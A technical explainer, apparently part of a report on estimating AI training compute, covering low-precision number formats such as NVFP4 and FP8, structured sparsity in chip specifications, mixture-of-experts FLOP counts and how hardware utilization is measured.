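For most of the run, the NVFP4 loss was less than 1 percent above the FP8 loss. The gap widened to slightly over 1.5 percent near the end, when NVIDIA lowered the learning rate. Benchmark scores were similar, and neither model led on all of them. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58 and the FP8 model 62.62. The NVFP4 model scored higher on multilingual tasks (80.2 to 77.9) and lower on coding (56.7 to 59.5).

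If the goal is an equal benchmark score rather than an equal loss, these results suggest an exchange rate near 1. But benchmarks are noisy enough that a loss gap of this size could easily go unnoticed.

NVIDIA reduced the gap from 1.5 to 0.5 percent by switching only the forward pass to BF16 for the last 18 percent of training, although just 6 percent of the run's operations were in BF16. A BF16 operation was therefore worth much more in the forward pass at the end of the run than it would have been on average, a difference that a single rate per format doesn't reflect.

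*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that the software in this study simulated NVFP4 by rounding the numbers and then multiplying them in BF16, so the chips never performed a 4-bit multiplication. The loss figures are still informative about rounding, but anyone estimating the run's compute from its hardware would need to use the BF16 peak.

### An exchange rate from measured losses

The NVFP4 study also includes a direct measurement of how many extra tokens a format needs. NVIDIA trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens in BF16, NVFP4 and MXFP4. The final loss was about 1.5 percent above BF16 for NVFP4 and about 2.5 percent above it for MXFP4. NVIDIA then gave the MXFP4 version more data, and it matched the NVFP4 loss after 1.36 trillion tokens, or 36 percent more. The model's size was the same, so the number of operations also rose by 36 percent:

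1 ÷ 1.36 = 0.74

An MXFP4 operation in this experiment was therefore worth 0.74 NVFP4 operations. This rate compares the two formats with each other, not with 16-bit training. Because both formats use 4 bits, equal counting and bit weighting would each have given a rate of 1.

Estimating a rate against BF16 requires extrapolation. The 36 percent of extra tokens closed a gap of about one percentage point. If each further point requires another 36 percent, NVFP4, which trails BF16 by 1.5 points, needs 1.36^1.5 = 1.59 times as many tokens to match it, for a rate of 0.63. MXFP4, which trails by 2.5 points, needs 1.36^2.5 = 2.16 times as many, for a rate of 0.46. Both rates are probably somewhat too high, because loss falls more slowly as training continues.

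Better recipes have since narrowed the gap. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared methods from NVIDIA and the Quartet researchers and combined the best parts. The combined recipe replaces stochastic rounding with a method that is also correct on average but less noisy. For most other values, it tries two scales per block and keeps the more accurate one. The team trained two models on 1 trillion tokens each. The gap to BF16 was under 1.2 percent for a model with 8 billion parameters and under 0.81 percent for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion, 3 billion of them active. With NVIDIA's older recipe, the gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points larger, differences that exceeded the variation across three repeated runs.

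The same extrapolation gives a rough rate for each of the runs with about a trillion tokens:

| Training run | Loss gap to BF16 | Estimated worth of one operation (BF16 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| FP8, DeepSeek, 16 and 230 billion parameters | under 0.25% | 0.93 or more |
| NVFP4, NVIDIA 2025, 8 billion | about 1.5% | 0.63 |
| MXFP4, NVIDIA 2025, 8 billion | about 2.5% | 0.46 |
| NVFP4, combined recipe 2026, 8 billion | under 1.2% | 0.69 or more |
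| NVFP4, combined recipe 2026, 30 billion (3 active) | under 0.81% | 0.78 or more |

The estimates are least certain for models other than NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter model, because how much training it takes to close a gap depends on the model and the data. Even so, every rate is well above the rate bit weighting implies. Counting all operations equally is close to correct for FP8, but it overstates the amount of training in the 4-bit formats by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.2.

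These rates also describe mixtures of formats. In all the 4-bit runs, about 15 percent of the network stayed in BF16. If each BF16 operation counts as one full operation, a rate of 0.63 for the mixture implies a rate of about 0.57 for the NVFP4 operations alone.

### Large models trained in 4 bits

The two large models that NVIDIA trained in NVFP4 and released in 2026 used real 4-bit multiplications. *Nemotron 3 Super* has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* has 550 billion, 55 billion of them active, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, Ultra's training compute was 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 21 times that of GPT-3. NVIDIA describes Ultra as the largest demonstration so far of stable and accurate training in NVFP4.

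Training a second copy of such a model in BF16 would be very expensive, so NVIDIA estimated Ultra's loss gap from short branches. It took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched them to BF16 and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. On average, the loss of the BF16 branches was about 0.3 percent lower. NVFP4's true loss gap may be larger, because a branch that starts from a 4-bit model may not fully recover from the earlier rounding.

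By the end of the last branch, the gap had fallen to 0.03 percent, but this isn't good evidence that NVFP4 had caught up, because the training loss had begun to diverge in both formats. Switching to BF16 did not stop the divergence, so NVFP4 probably didn't cause it.

The gap seems to shrink as models grow. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* reports a gap of under 1 percent for a model with 3 billion active parameters and under 0.6 percent for one with 8 billion. A smaller gap does not necessarily bring the exchange rate closer to 1, because extra tokens reduce the loss only slightly in a long run of a large model. Closing a gap of 0.3 percent in such a run can therefore take a larger share of extra training than it would in a small run.

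NVIDIA also tested whether Super would benefit from higher precision. After 19 trillion tokens, it switched a copy to MXFP8 and trained it for another 1.6 trillion. The loss improved but task scores did not, and NVIDIA kept NVFP4 for the whole run.

### Whether more training can always close the gap

An exchange rate exists only if the shorter format can reach the target loss. Under the scaling laws of Kumar and Castro, it always can, given enough parameters and tokens. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* that rounding also causes an error that no amount of training removes.

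They illustrate this with a one-parameter model. The parameter's ideal value is 0.25, but the forward pass rounds it to a whole number, so the best available value is 0. Each training step moves the unrounded parameter a little toward the value that seems better. When the rounded value is 0, the parameter drifts up until it rounds to 1, and the next step pushes it back down. The rounded value repeats the sequence 1, 0, 0, 0 forever, so it is wrong a quarter of the time.

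Kim and colleagues added a constant error for each pass to Castro's formula and fitted the new formula to 375 runs of models with 280 to 910 million parameters. They also tested it on Castro and colleagues' published runs. The new formula reduced the squared error by a factor of 1.6 to 11 when predicting the loss of models that were larger than those used for the fit, or trained on more data.

With a constant error, the best precision depends on the compute budget. In a small run, the speed of 4-bit operations outweighs the error. In a large one, the other sources of loss have shrunk, so the error matters more. If NVFP4 is three times as fast as BF16 and MXFP8 is 1.8 times as fast, MXFP8 is the better choice under the formula for the forward pass from about 10²⁰ FLOP, and for both passes from about 5 × 10²² FLOP. The thresholds differ because rounding raises the loss more in the forward pass.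 In a model with 430 million parameters, Kim and colleagues found that NVFP4 raised the loss by 0.9 to 1.2 percent when used only in the forward pass, and by 0.3 to 0.7 percent when used only in the backward pass.

Nemotron 3 Ultra is far beyond both thresholds, and its estimated loss gap is small. This is some evidence against a large constant error, but the test is imperfect because NVIDIA kept the most sensitive layers in longer formats and did not compare Ultra with an MXFP8 run of equal cost, which is the comparison the formula describes.

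Theory does not settle the question either. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) analyzes a simplified training problem with stochastic rounding and finds that low precision need not limit how far the error can fall. But where the rounding happens in the computation can change how quickly the error falls as the budget grows. If the error falls at different speeds in two formats, the exchange rate between them changes with the size of the run.

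### Long runs

Short training runs are a poor guide to how a low-precision recipe will perform in long ones. When Agrusa and colleagues used NVFP4 for every linear layer of their 8-billion-parameter model, training looked normal at first but diverged after 300 billion tokens. A close variant of the recipe had worked without any BF16 layers on small models and short runs. Some of the weaker recipes were also ahead early in training, and the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

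Many published comparisons stop near or before that point. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that a new correction method reduced the gap to BF16 from 0.94 to 0.59 percent in a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) repeats NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter setup, but with 189 billion tokens instead of a trillion. It uses one run per format, which is too few to tell a small difference from chance.

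The need for BF16 layers may also depend on the model's design. Dory1.0-4B's developers did not exempt the first or last layers during their long NVFP4 stage. The model keeps its internal values within a fixed range, which may make it less sensitive to rounding.

A long run can also accumulate damage that does not show up in the loss. By the end of Nemotron 3 Super's training, 7 percent of its parameters were receiving corrections of exactly zero. In a test on a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero corrections as BF16 after a trillion tokens, because it rounded tiny ones to zero. BF16 reached a similar number after 10 trillion tokens, so NVFP4 may only speed up something that also happens in BF16.

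### Reinforcement learning and later compression

Loss-matched rates are hard to apply to reinforcement learning, where developers care about how well the model's answers score, not how well it predicts a fixed text. Many of the operations go into generating answers, often in a different format from the one used for training. The two versions of the model then round differently, so the training version learns from answers it would not have given in exactly the same way. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* compares five combinations of formats. Training in NVFP4 and generating in FP8, with a statistical correction for the mismatch, came within 2 percent of the performance of using BF16 for both. Turning this into an exchange rate would require knowing how much longer the low-precision run needs to reach the same performance.

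Compression after training can change the rate as well. Developers often train a model in BF16 and then round its parameters to 4 bits or fewer to make it cheaper to run. Kumar and colleagues found that this rounding does more harm to models trained on more tokens per parameter, perhaps because their parameters hold more information. In their smallest models, the harm eventually grew faster than the benefit of further training, so additional 16-bit operations made the compressed model worse. Rounding did less harm to models that had been trained in low precision. A comparison made before compression can therefore undervalue low-precision operations if the developer plans to release a 4-bit model.

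The harm from lower precision can be small in practice. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares the BF16 version of Nemotron 3.5 Super with the NVFP4 version that NVIDIA released. Both solved 52.2 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. The NVFP4 version scored lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work (22.1 versus 24.4), and higher on GDPval, a set of professional tasks (19.1 versus 17.2).

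## Sparse operations in chip specifications and in models

A sparse computation saves time by skipping operations that would not affect the result. Chip makers include skipped operations in some of their peak speeds, while analysts leave them out when calculating the training compute of mixture-of-experts models. Confusing these two conventions can make a compute estimate wrong by a factor of two for a chip and by much more for a model.

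### How a chip skips half the work

Since the A100, NVIDIA's Tensor Cores have supported a pattern called 2:4 structured sparsity, in which at least two of every four consecutive parameters are zero. Trained models contain few exact zeros, so software has to create them. The simplest method, according to Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks*, is to remove the two values closest to zero in each group of four. For an invented matrix with four rows, this gives:

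| Original row | After pruning | Stored values | Stored positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, −0.1, 0.2, −0.7 | 0.9, 0, 0, −0.7 | 0.9, −0.7 | 1, 4 |
| 0.6, 0.5, −0.1, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.5 | 1, 2 |
| −0.8, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 | −0.8, 0, 0.4, 0 | −0.8, 0.4 | 1, 3 |
| 0.1, −0.6, 0.3, 0.5 | 0, −0.6, 0, 0.5 | −0.6, 0.5 | 2, 4 |

Each position takes 2 bits. In a 16-bit format, a group therefore shrinks from 64 bits to 36, a saving of 44 percent.

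Suppose the chip multiplies this matrix by the inputs 3, 1, 2 and 1. The original first row would give 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3. For the pruned row, the chip uses the stored positions to pick out the first and fourth inputs and calculates 0.9 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.0. The whole matrix takes 8 multiply-adds instead of 16, so the same circuits finish in half the time.

The sparse peak includes all 16 operations, even the half that the chip skips. The chip finishes in half the time, so its rated speed doubles, although it performs no more multiplications per second than before. Only one of the two matrices in a multiplication can be sparse.

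### Where the footnote sits

NVIDIA's H100 data sheet lists a peak BF16 speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, with an asterisk after the format's name. The footnote reads: "Shown with sparsity. Specifications 1/2 lower without sparsity." Someone who copies the number into a spreadsheet can easily lose the asterisk.

Comparing one chip's dense speed with another's sparse speed can distort a trend in either direction. The A100's dense BF16 peak is 312 trillion FLOP/s. Comparing it with the H100's listed 1,979 trillion, which assumes sparsity, gives a 6.3-fold improvement, twice the true one. For Rubin, NVIDIA lists the dense BF16 speed, 4,000 trillion. An analyst who uses the listed speeds of both chips would conclude that speed only doubled from the H100 to Rubin, when the dense speed quadrupled.

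Headline figures for large systems can combine sparsity with a short number format. NVIDIA (2022) introduced the H100 by advertising a 256-chip system that supplied one exaFLOP of sparse FP8 compute, or a million trillion operations per second. The same system's dense BF16 peak is about a quarter of that. US export rules score chips on their dense speed, so sparsity doesn't inflate their scores.

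### What pruning costs in accuracy

Mishra and colleagues found that pruning causes little or no loss of accuracy if developers then retrain the model. They trained each model normally, pruned it once and then repeated the whole training with the zeros held in place. The image classifier ResNet-50 scored 76.1 percent before pruning and 76.2 percent after retraining. The language model BERT Large scored 91.9 on a reading-comprehension test both times. Some small image classifiers lost between one and four points, but recovered them when the team rearranged the columns of each matrix before pruning, so that fewer large values fell into the same group.

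Repeating the training of a current language model would be very expensive, so developers usually retrain it for a shorter time. In *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, Qin (2026) compared several versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, all running in FP8. Perplexity is the loss on an exponential scale, so lower is better. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Version | Perplexity | GSM8K problems solved |
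|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6.36 | 55% |
| Pruned, not retrained | 17.82 | 3% |
| Pruned, retrained on 1 billion tokens | 8.25 | 31% |
| Pruned, retrained on 13 billion tokens | 8.19 | 63% |

The test used only 250 problems, so the last version's lead over the dense one may be due to chance. The two retrained versions have almost the same perplexity, but one solved twice as many problems as the other, so perplexity alone would have made the weaker model look nearly as good. Their training data also differed, so the longer retraining may not be the only reason for the gap.

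On an H100, adding 2:4 sparsity to FP8 made the linear layers about 1.4 times as fast, well short of the factor of two in the specifications. Attention and other steps did not speed up, so the complete model processed prompts only 27 percent faster and generated text only 16 to 18 percent faster. With small inputs, sparse multiplication can be slower than dense multiplication. *SpenseGPT* (2026) reports this for a 32-billion-parameter model on a Blackwell chip, where the speed-up came close to two only with large inputs.

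Developers can usually gain more by switching to a shorter number format than by using sparse operations. Sparse 16-bit and dense FP8 operations have the same peak speed on the H100, but Qin found that the sparse version took about a third longer in practice and had errors 5 to 16 times as large. Each extra bit roughly halves the rounding error, but 2:4 pruning deletes values, which causes an error of 36 percent for normally distributed numbers however precisely the chip stores the rest. Storing the remaining values in 8 bits each, along with their positions, takes as much memory as storing the full matrix in a 5-bit integer format, which has an error of only 5.5 percent.

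Sparsity is most useful once a model already runs in the shortest format its chip supports. On Blackwell that format is NVFP4. The hardware requires a stricter sparsity pattern for NVFP4, which divides each group of eight values into four neighboring pairs and keeps two whole pairs. After retraining on a billion tokens, Qin's model with this pattern solved 13 percent of the GSM8K problems in NVFP4, compared with 46 percent for the dense model.

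Few developers use 2:4 sparsity. Qin notes that vLLM, one of the most popular programs for running language models, dropped support for it in 2026 because of low demand. *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), described it as something "which no one uses". That is an exaggeration, but the low use is a good reason not to treat peak figures that assume sparsity as usable capacity.

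### Why sparsity helps training less

Training uses three matrix multiplications per layer, which account for the 6 operations per parameter per token in the usual formula. With 2:4 sparse parameters, the forward pass needs 1 operation instead of 2. This reduces the total from 6 to 5, so training could be at most 1.2 times as fast.

The pattern must hold along both rows and columns to speed up the backward pass as well, because the training software sends the error signal to the layer below by multiplying by the parameter matrix with its rows and columns swapped. In the example above, every row has two zeros, but the first column (0.9, 0.6, −0.8, 0) has only one. Software can choose the zeros so that rows and columns both fit the pattern, but this leaves it less freedom to keep the largest values. Even then, 4 of the 6 operations remain, because the multiplication that calculates the corrections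 does not use the parameters. The maximum speed-up is therefore a factor of 1.5, before counting the time it takes to choose the zeros.

Mishra and colleagues could choose which parameters of a finished model to set to zero, but a developer who wants sparsity from the start of training doesn't yet know which parameters will matter. The researchers suggested that the pattern of zeros may have to change during training.

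No developer appears to have pretrained a large language model with 2:4 sparsity, although companies publish little about how they train their largest models. Researchers have tried it on a smaller scale. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) aims to speed up pretraining, and it reports that a team in 2023 explored ways to train BERT and image models with matrices that were sparse in both directions. *ELAS* (2026) prunes activations instead of parameters during pretraining. Other methods, including *CAST* (2025) and *SparseForge* (2026), start with a densely trained model. *SparseForge* covers models from 124 million to 16 billion parameters. The dense peak is therefore the right one for estimating the training compute of known large models.

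### Rubin's 50 and 35

Rubin's two NVFP4 speeds, 50,000 trillion FLOP/s for inference and 35,000 trillion for training, differ because only the first assumes sparsity. When NVIDIA first announced the 50,000 figure in 2025, Patel and colleagues took it for a dense speed. NVIDIA later labeled the two figures "Transformer Engine compute" and "Dense compute" in a technical description, and its current specifications call them sparse and dense.

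The inference figure also inflated a comparison with Blackwell. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reported that Rubin had five times Blackwell's inference performance, based on 50,000 trillion FLOP/s for Rubin and 10,000 trillion for Blackwell. But 10,000 trillion is Blackwell's dense speed. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast if both speeds are dense, and 2.5 times as fast if both are sparse.

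NVIDIA attributes the higher speed to "adaptive compression", or more recently "adaptive sparsity", which finds values to skip while the model is running. In *Vera Rubin*, another SemiAnalysis report, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) wrote in February that the hardware removes only values that are already zero and so doesn't change the model's accuracy. If so, the speed depends on how many zeros the data contains.

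NVIDIA's later accounts describe a method that can also discard nonzero values. In the attention step, the model calculates a score for each pair of tokens, converts the scores into weights and uses these to average information from the tokens. NVIDIA says Rubin calculates all the scores, then compresses them into a 2:4 form that keeps two of every four, so the remaining steps process only half of them. If three or four scores in a group are nonzero, the chip has to drop at least one that would have affected the result.

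At Hot Chips 2026, an annual conference on processor design, NVIDIA said that Rubin also skips values close to zero in the linear layers. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports several other details from the talk:

- The 2:4 format is more general than the earlier one for NVFP4, which probably means that Rubin no longer has to keep or drop values in pairs.
- Users switch sparsity on with a setting in the software that runs the model.
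- Most models need no changes or retraining, according to NVIDIA.
- The later steps of attention run about twice as fast.

As evidence of accuracy, NVIDIA presented benchmark results for a large Qwen3.5 model, and the sparse version scored close to the dense one. It also showed a pair of nearly identical generated images, which ServeTheHome pointed out were a single, handpicked example.

Qin's experiments on older chips offer some independent evidence. Keeping the two highest of every four attention scores sometimes worked better than rounding them to a shorter format, especially for finding information in long texts, though it never improved mathematical reasoning. Pruning the scores in software made this part of attention run at about half its dense speed, but Rubin's compression hardware could fix that. Pruning looks less promising in the linear layers. When Qin pruned their inputs in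 Qwen3-8B, the model scored 26 points lower on GSM8K than with MXFP4. Rubin's method of choosing what to skip may be better, but outside tests would need to show that models stay accurate with it without retraining.

### The ratio is no longer two

Rubin's sparse NVFP4 speed is only 1.43 times its dense speed, and the ratio had already changed with Blackwell Ultra. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second:

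| Chip and format | Dense peak | Sparse peak | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 312 | 624 | 2 |
| H100, FP8 | 1,979 | 3,958 | 2 |
| Blackwell, NVFP4 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2 |
| Blackwell Ultra, NVFP4 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 1.33 |
| Rubin, NVFP4 | 35,000 | 50,000 | 1.43 |

For Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA increased dense speed by 50% and left sparse speed unchanged. Chu and colleagues see this as a response to the low use of structured sparsity. They add that AMD removed support for structured sparsity from the MI355X's MXFP8, MXFP6 and MXFP4 formats to save chip area.

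Analysts have often halved a chip's sparse peak to estimate its dense peak. For Rubin, this would give 25,000 trillion FLOP/s instead of 35,000 trillion, an underestimate of 29 percent. For Blackwell Ultra, the result would be a third too low. A chip database therefore needs separate entries for dense and sparse speeds, because one conversion factor no longer works for every chip.

NVIDIA has also changed how it lays out its specifications. It lists two FP4 speeds for a Blackwell Ultra rack, with the sparse one first. Rubin's table instead labels speeds by intended use, as "inference" or "training", but a developer who runs a model on Rubin without turning on sparsity is limited to the "training" speed.

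### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model skips whole blocks of parameters because each token passes through only a few of its experts. The other experts' parameters require no multiplications for that token, even though they are not zero, so the training formula has to count only the active parameters.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using all the parameters gives:

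6 × 671 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Using only the active ones gives:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The second result is the correct estimate, and the first is 18 times as high. The two fall on opposite sides of 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The same is true of the other large mixture-of-experts models whose training data and parameter counts appear in earlier sections:

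| Model | Total and active parameters, billions | Tokens, trillions | FLOP using total parameters | FLOP using active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 and 37 | 14.8 | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 and 55 | 20 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Trinity Large | 400 and 13 | 17 | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 and 12 | 25 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |

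*FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* explains that the total number of parameters still matters for memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of eight H100s. A model can therefore need many chips even if its training compute is modest.

Counting only active parameters gives the number of operations the chips perform, so analysts should compare the result with a dense peak. The usual formula would need a similar correction for a model trained with 2:4 sparsity, because it would still give 6 operations per parameter per token, including parameters set to zero, while the chips would perform only 4 or 5.

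## From peak specification to sustained speed

A chip that trains a language model usually runs at less than half its stated peak speed. Part of the gap arises inside the chip, which can't hold its top clock speed under full load and often waits for data from memory. The rest arises because thousands of chips wait for one another and all of them stop when one fails. Anyone who estimates training compute from hardware has to account for these losses with one number, the utilization.

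### Clock speed and power

NVIDIA's dense BF16 peak for the H100 assumes the highest clock speed its Tensor Cores can reach. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, reproduce the figure from the chip's 132 processors, each of which performs 4,096 operations per clock cycle in 16-bit formats, and a clock of 1,830 MHz:

132 × 4,096 × 1,830 × 10⁶ = 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s

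The H100 lowers its clock speed when it gets too hot or reaches its 700-watt power limit. Pedersen and colleagues recorded clock speeds from about 1,200 to 1,560 MHz while one H100 continuously multiplied large BF16 matrices. The average was 1,352 MHz, or 74 percent of the chip's maximum clock speed. At that average, the chip can reach at most 731 trillion FLOP/s, even if its Tensor Cores are busy in every cycle.

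The weather may also affect sustained speed slightly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the training speed of Meta's largest Llama 3 model varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, which would fit an effect of temperature on the chips' clock speed.

### The best speed on large matrix multiplications

Multiplying two large matrices is the most favorable real task for an AI chip, so testers use it to check the stated peak. Results vary widely:

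| Chip | Share of stated peak |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX 5060 Ti, a gaming card | 108% |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090, a gaming card | 103% |
| NVIDIA L40S, a data-center chip | about 75% |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark, a desktop computer | about 70% |
| NVIDIA GB200, a Blackwell data-center chip | about 55% |
| AMD MI300X, a data-center chip | about 47% |

The first four results come from *LLMQ* (2025), which presents software for training on cheaper hardware. Gaming cards can exceed 100 percent, presumably because they run faster than the clock speed in their specifications. The GB200 figure is from Pedersen and colleagues, who kept the chip multiplying FP16 matrices for 50 minutes.

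The MI300X is the clearest case of a peak specification misleading buyers. Its stated BF16 peak is 1,307 trillion FLOP/s, 32 percent above the H100's. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an independent test in which the chip reached only about 620 trillion FLOP/s and was slower than the H100. After five months of testing, Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, called the on-paper specifications "not representative" of real performance.

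*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* attributes the MI300X's shortfall from peak speed to AMD's immature software. The power limit may also contribute, since SemiAnalysis' *MI300X vs H100* lists it as 750 watts, only 7 percent more than for the H100. In training, SemiAnalysis found that AMD's chip reached less than 30 percent of its peak, while NVIDIA's chips often reached 40 percent. That is at most 392 trillion FLOP/s for the MI300X, against 396 trillion for the H100, so AMD's lead in peak speed disappeared in practice. AMD's software may have improved since these tests.

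Independent data on newer chips is scarce. As late as October 2026, *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) reported no known earlier published comparison of NVIDIA's B200 and B300 across both AI and scientific programs.

Shorter number formats also gain less speed than their specifications promise. On a GB200, Pedersen and colleagues compared three formats with TF32:

| Format | Stated speed-up over TF32 | Measured speed-up |
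|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2 | 1.78 |
| FP8 | 4 | 3.27 |
| NVFP4 | 8 | 6.10 |

NVFP4 was therefore 3.4 times as fast as BF16, not four times. One reason is that the chip has to load and apply the scale factors for each block of numbers. Software can also affect speed. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports disappointing FP8 speeds on a gaming card and suggests that the program that selects the multiplication routine may have chosen poorly. The gain shrinks further over a whole training step. In *LLMQ*, training was about 50 percent faster in FP8 than in BF16, although the chips' stated peak is twice as high in FP8.

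Few complete programs get close even to the measured maximum speed. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) tested a LINPACK-type program, which solves a large system of equations, on AMD's MI300A. The program reached 61 percent of the best FP16 speed measured for matrix multiplication with the same software library.

### Waiting for memory and for other chips

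An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, so it must perform about 295 operations per byte read to reach its peak speed. Large matrix multiplications exceed this ratio because they use each number many times. Other steps, such as those that keep values within a stable range, use each number only a few times. According to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, such steps make up a small share of the operations but a large share of the running time.

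The "GPU utilization" that monitoring tools display doesn't reveal this problem because, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out, it can stay high while the chip waits for memory and does little arithmetic. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) reports an extreme case, a video recommendation model that trained at 1.43 percent of its chips' peak. Such models spend most of their time looking up rows in huge tables.

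Large models also need many chips, which have to exchange data. Developers often give each group of chips a few of the network's layers and pass small batches of data from group to group, as on an assembly line. The last group has nothing to do until the first batch arrives, and the first group runs out of work early. With p groups and m small batches, the idle share of each step (the "pipeline bubble") is:

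(p − 1) ÷ (p + m − 1)

With 8 groups and 32 batches, the idle share is 7 ÷ 39, or 18 percent. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that DeepSeek used a more efficient schedule for V3 but still lost 2.06 seconds of each 19.9-second step to idle time. DeepSeek also set aside up to 20 of the processors on each H800 for communication. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and NVIDIA cut the speed of its links to other chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with export rules. The BF16 peak stayed the same, so it does not reflect the slower links.

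If the total batch stays the same, adding chips makes each one spend more of its time waiting, because it has less work between exchanges. ByteDance's *MegaScale* (2024) trained a 175-billion-parameter model at 59.1 percent of peak on a smaller cluster and at 55.2 percent on 12,288 chips. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reports a drop from 32.5 to 27.9 percent for a mixture-of-experts model with 352 billion parameters.

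Some of the waiting is avoidable. ByteDance gained 6.2 percentage points of utilization by letting chips calculate while they exchanged data. One team that Pedersen and colleagues worked with had left a debugging option on, which made 256 H100s check every exchange through their slower CPUs. Turning it off raised utilization by a factor of 2.5.

### MFU, HFU and activation recomputation

There are two common ways to express how much of the peak a training run achieves. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, define them as follows:

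model FLOP utilization (MFU) = operations the model requires per second ÷ peak speed

hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) = operations the chips perform per second ÷ peak speed

HFU is higher than MFU whenever the chips repeat work, usually because they are short of memory. The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, which can take up more memory than the chips have. The software can save space through activation recomputation, which means discarding most activations and calculating them again when needed. If this covers the whole network, the chips perform a second forward pass, and the number of operations per parameter per token rises from 6 to 8. A run with an HFU of 40 percent then has an MFU of 30 percent.

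Korthikanti and colleagues found that full recomputation lengthened training by 30 to 40 percent. They proposed recomputing only the part of the attention step that takes up much memory but needs few operations. For GPT-3, this cuts activation memory by 70 percent and increases operations by 2.7 percent. Together with a better way of dividing activations among chips, this method raised the MFU of a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s from 42.1 to 54.2 percent.

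Older papers often report HFU without calling it that. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) reached 52 percent of peak on 3,072 chips in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) notes that the 2021 paper's formula for training time uses 8 operations per parameter per token, so the 52 percent includes recomputation. MFU was about three quarters of that, or 39 percent. An estimate of training compute that multiplies chip-hours by HFU also counts the recomputation, so it can be a third too high.

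MFU can also be wrong because software miscounts the operations a model requires. One mixture-of-experts job at NVIDIA looked like one of the most efficient on the cluster because it reported an MFU of 54 percent, but the correct figure was 18 percent. The software had assumed that the experts worked on the model's full width of 2,048 values per token, but the model first compressed these to 512.

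Pedersen and colleagues discovered the mistake using counters inside the chips. Their method multiplies the share of cycles in which the Tensor Cores are active by the ratio of the actual clock speed to the maximum. This requires no knowledge of the model, but the result is closer to HFU because the counters also include repeated work and operations on the zeros that software adds when a matrix doesn't fit the hardware's block size.

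### Which peak the percentage refers to

A utilization percentage is meaningless without the number format of the peak. Suppose a Rubin chip sustains 3,000 trillion FLOP/s in a run that performs 84 percent of its operations in NVFP4 and 16 percent in BF16:

| Peak speed used, trillion FLOP/s | MFU |
|---|---|
| BF16: 4,000 | 75% |
| Average for this mixture: 15,625 | 19% |
| Dense NVFP4: 35,000 | 9% |

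Researchers use all three conventions. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, always divides by the BF16 peak. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* uses the peak of the format in which the model trains. Pedersen and colleagues calculate an average peak for mixtures of formats. A run in a format shorter than BF16 can exceed 100 percent utilization under the BF16 convention, as *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) warns.

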